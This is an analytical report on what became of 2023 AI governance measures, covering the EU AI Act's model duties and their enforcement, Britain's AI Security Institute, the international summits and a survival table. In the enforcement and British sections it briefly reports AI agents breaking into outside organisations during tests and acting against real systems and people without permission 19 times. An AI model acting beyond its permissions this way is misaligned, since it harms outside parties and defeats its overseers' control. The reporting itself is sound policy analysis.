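European lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT came out, and nearly failed to pass the AI Act because of them. These duties still took effect on time in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, also on time. The duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were delayed, although the Commission had planned them since 2021.

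The EU made this change in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on models.

| | Duties on general-purpose models | Duties on high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | A small number of developers, the largest of them American | Companies in many industries, including many small European ones |
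| Practical guidance | A code of practice, ready in July 2025 | Technical standards, which are late |
| Who enforces them | Mainly the Commission's AI Office | Mostly national authorities |
| Original start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products |
| Start after the Omnibus | Unchanged | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

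The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities, so keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about supervising AI, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

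The duties on models needed neither those standards nor 27 new authorities. Independent experts had written the code of practice in less than a year, and a single office in Brussels could oversee the few companies concerned.

Lawmakers had also phased in the rules for developers. For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone, and the AI Office held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" to help developers improve how they assess and reduce risks. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the duties on new models already applied, so there was less to gain from postponing them.

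Politics probably also helps explain why only one part of the law was delayed. In July 2025, dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in both parts, and they got it only for the part that affected them most. Delaying the other part, the duties on models, would have helped mainly American companies.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems made to produce fake nude images of real people without their consent, which had spread since the EU passed the Act. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers acted within months of this harm becoming conspicuous, while the same amendment gave companies more time to prevent harms that lawmakers had anticipated in 2021.

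### The first test of the European rules

The AI Office can now demand information, examine a model, order the developer to reduce the model's risks, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the European market. The risks it oversees include hacking and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). No US federal body has comparable powers under an AI law.

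The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into outside organisations that summer, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption covers testing, and the break-ins happened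 during tests. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. If the lawyers are right, Europe's rules have much the same gap as Biden's order, which did not say how companies should contain agents during a test.

The AI Office is also small for the job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

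The EU also faces American pressure. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A fine on OpenAI would presumably provoke him just as much. Meta has refused to sign the code of practice, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both companies must still obey the Act.

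Anton Leicht, the critic of early rules, thinks the European approach has already faltered. According to Schwab and colleagues, his view is that the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He is right that the high-risk rules have been delayed and may be right about enforcement, but the duties on models have so far stayed on schedule.

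Those duties are also rare. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, and none outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law.

The European rules may protect people elsewhere, depending on what developers change to comply. A company can write extra documents for European regulators and give other countries nothing. But if it makes a model safer to satisfy the Commission, it will probably sell the safer version everywhere, because maintaining separate versions is expensive.

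### Britain's institute and its missing law

Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded by the Conservatives, continued after Labour took power in July 2024. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. This brought its public image closer to the Trump administration's priorities, but its testing changed little because the institute had always worked mostly on weapons and hacking.

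Labour had also promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in late 2024 that a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the institute independent of ministers. The government postponed the bill in early 2025, apparently to stay aligned with Washington, and Parliament had not passed such a law by the end of 2026.

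The institute has managed well without one. OpenAI let the institute test its newest models in 2026, and the institute published the results even though they were alarming. In July 2026, it also disclosed that AI agents had acted against real systems and people without permission 19 times across ten of its own test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

The British institute can't make anyone act on its findings, a weakness it shares with nearly every testing body in the study by Schwab and colleagues. As long as companies cooperate, a law would add little to what the institute learns. It would matter a great deal if a company refused access or released a model that had done badly in testing, and Britain still has no way to deal with either case.

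### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits' official texts moved steadily away from the subject of the first one.

| Summit | What the texts say about safety | Who endorsed them |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety is one of three goals, with innovation and inclusion; governments will try to define when a model's risks become severe | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; a longer list of ministers, without China |
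| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be safe and trustworthy, among many other things; praise for the earlier summits' work on safety, but no warning of catastrophe | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust; voluntary projects only | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and Britain |

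The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and contained too little on national security.

France had chosen a broader agenda for the Paris summit, including jobs, energy use and access to AI, well before DeepSeek released R1. The release came three weeks before the summit but didn't cause the change of subject. Washington and Beijing both agreed to a summit text again in New Delhi because it required very little of either.

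The Seoul summit produced the most durable result of the four summits. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.AI, promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The promises were voluntary, but California and the EU later built on the idea of a written framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and developers that follow the safety chapter of the EU's code must write one. The code also includes a version of the second promise, which SB 53 does not. A company that follows the code may go ahead with a model only if it judges the model's risks acceptable.

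The network of institutes that governments agreed to create in Seoul also survived. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members, including the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its name has lost the word "safety" too. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests, which needs less political agreement than a summit declaration. Schwab and colleagues cite the think tank Chatham House, which argues that serious international coordination will become possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If so, the network may be more valuable than its present work suggests, because governments could build on it after such a crisis.

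### Which measures of 2023 survived

The table lists the main measures on AI models that governments took or agreed to in 2023. It leaves out Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which was always meant to be temporary.

| Measure | Legal form | Money and staff | Main opponents | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Companies' promises | None | Few | Still nominally in place; companies' compliance is uneven |
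| Biden's order: reports on powerful models | Executive order, using the Defense Production Act | No separate budget | Republicans, free-market groups, some investors | Trump revoked the order before the permanent rule was ready |
| Biden's order: agencies' own use of AI | Executive order, backed by a law of 2020 | Existing agencies | Few | The Trump administration replaced the guidance |
| American AI Safety Institute | Part of NIST, with no law of its own | $10 million a year | Few | Two new names; still tests models but publishes less |
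| EU duties on model developers | Binding law | An AI Office with 145 staff | France, Germany and Italy at first; later Meta and the Trump administration | In force; enforcement began on time |
| British AI Safety Institute | Government body with no law of its own | £100 million at first; now about eight times the American budget | Almost none | New name; larger and more capable |
| Bletchley Declaration | Political declaration | None | Almost none | Never withdrawn, but later summits changed the subject |
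| Bletchley agreement on testing | Voluntary | The institutes' staff | Almost none | Continues through separate agreements with companies |
| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary | The OECD collects companies' reports | Almost none | Still in place |
| China's measures on generative AI | Binding regulation | Existing regulators | Chinese companies and scholars, until the final text | In force |

Only the American reporting duty disappeared without a replacement of the same kind. With just one such case, it is hard to learn much from the list, because anything peculiar to that duty could explain its failure.

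Legal form alone does not explain which measures survived. An executive order is easy to revoke, but the two institutes and the companies' promises had even less legal protection and survived. Binding law did not ensure that rules took effect on time either, since the EU postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties on models, which are in the same Act.

Opposition explains more about which measures survived than legal form does. The reporting duty had determined opponents, and they won the next election. The EU's duties on models also had powerful opponents, but changing them would have required the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states. Measures with few opponents survived in almost any legal form. This suggests that a measure needs either few opponents or strong legal protection, though the high-risk rules fit this pattern less well. The pattern was drawn from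 these ten cases, so they can't also confirm it. SB 53 offers a small independent check, and it fits, because it is an ordinary state law that has so far outlasted determined opponents in Washington.

Funding affected how useful the measures were more than whether they survived. The Bletchley Declaration survives because it costs nothing to keep. Both testing institutes also survive, but the much better funded British one was more useful to the public in 2026.

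The cases also aren't independent, because the American ones all depended on the 2024 presidential election. If Kamala Harris had won, she would probably have kept Biden's order, and every measure in the table might have survived in some form. There would then have been much less evidence that executive orders do not last, even though the order itself would have been the same.
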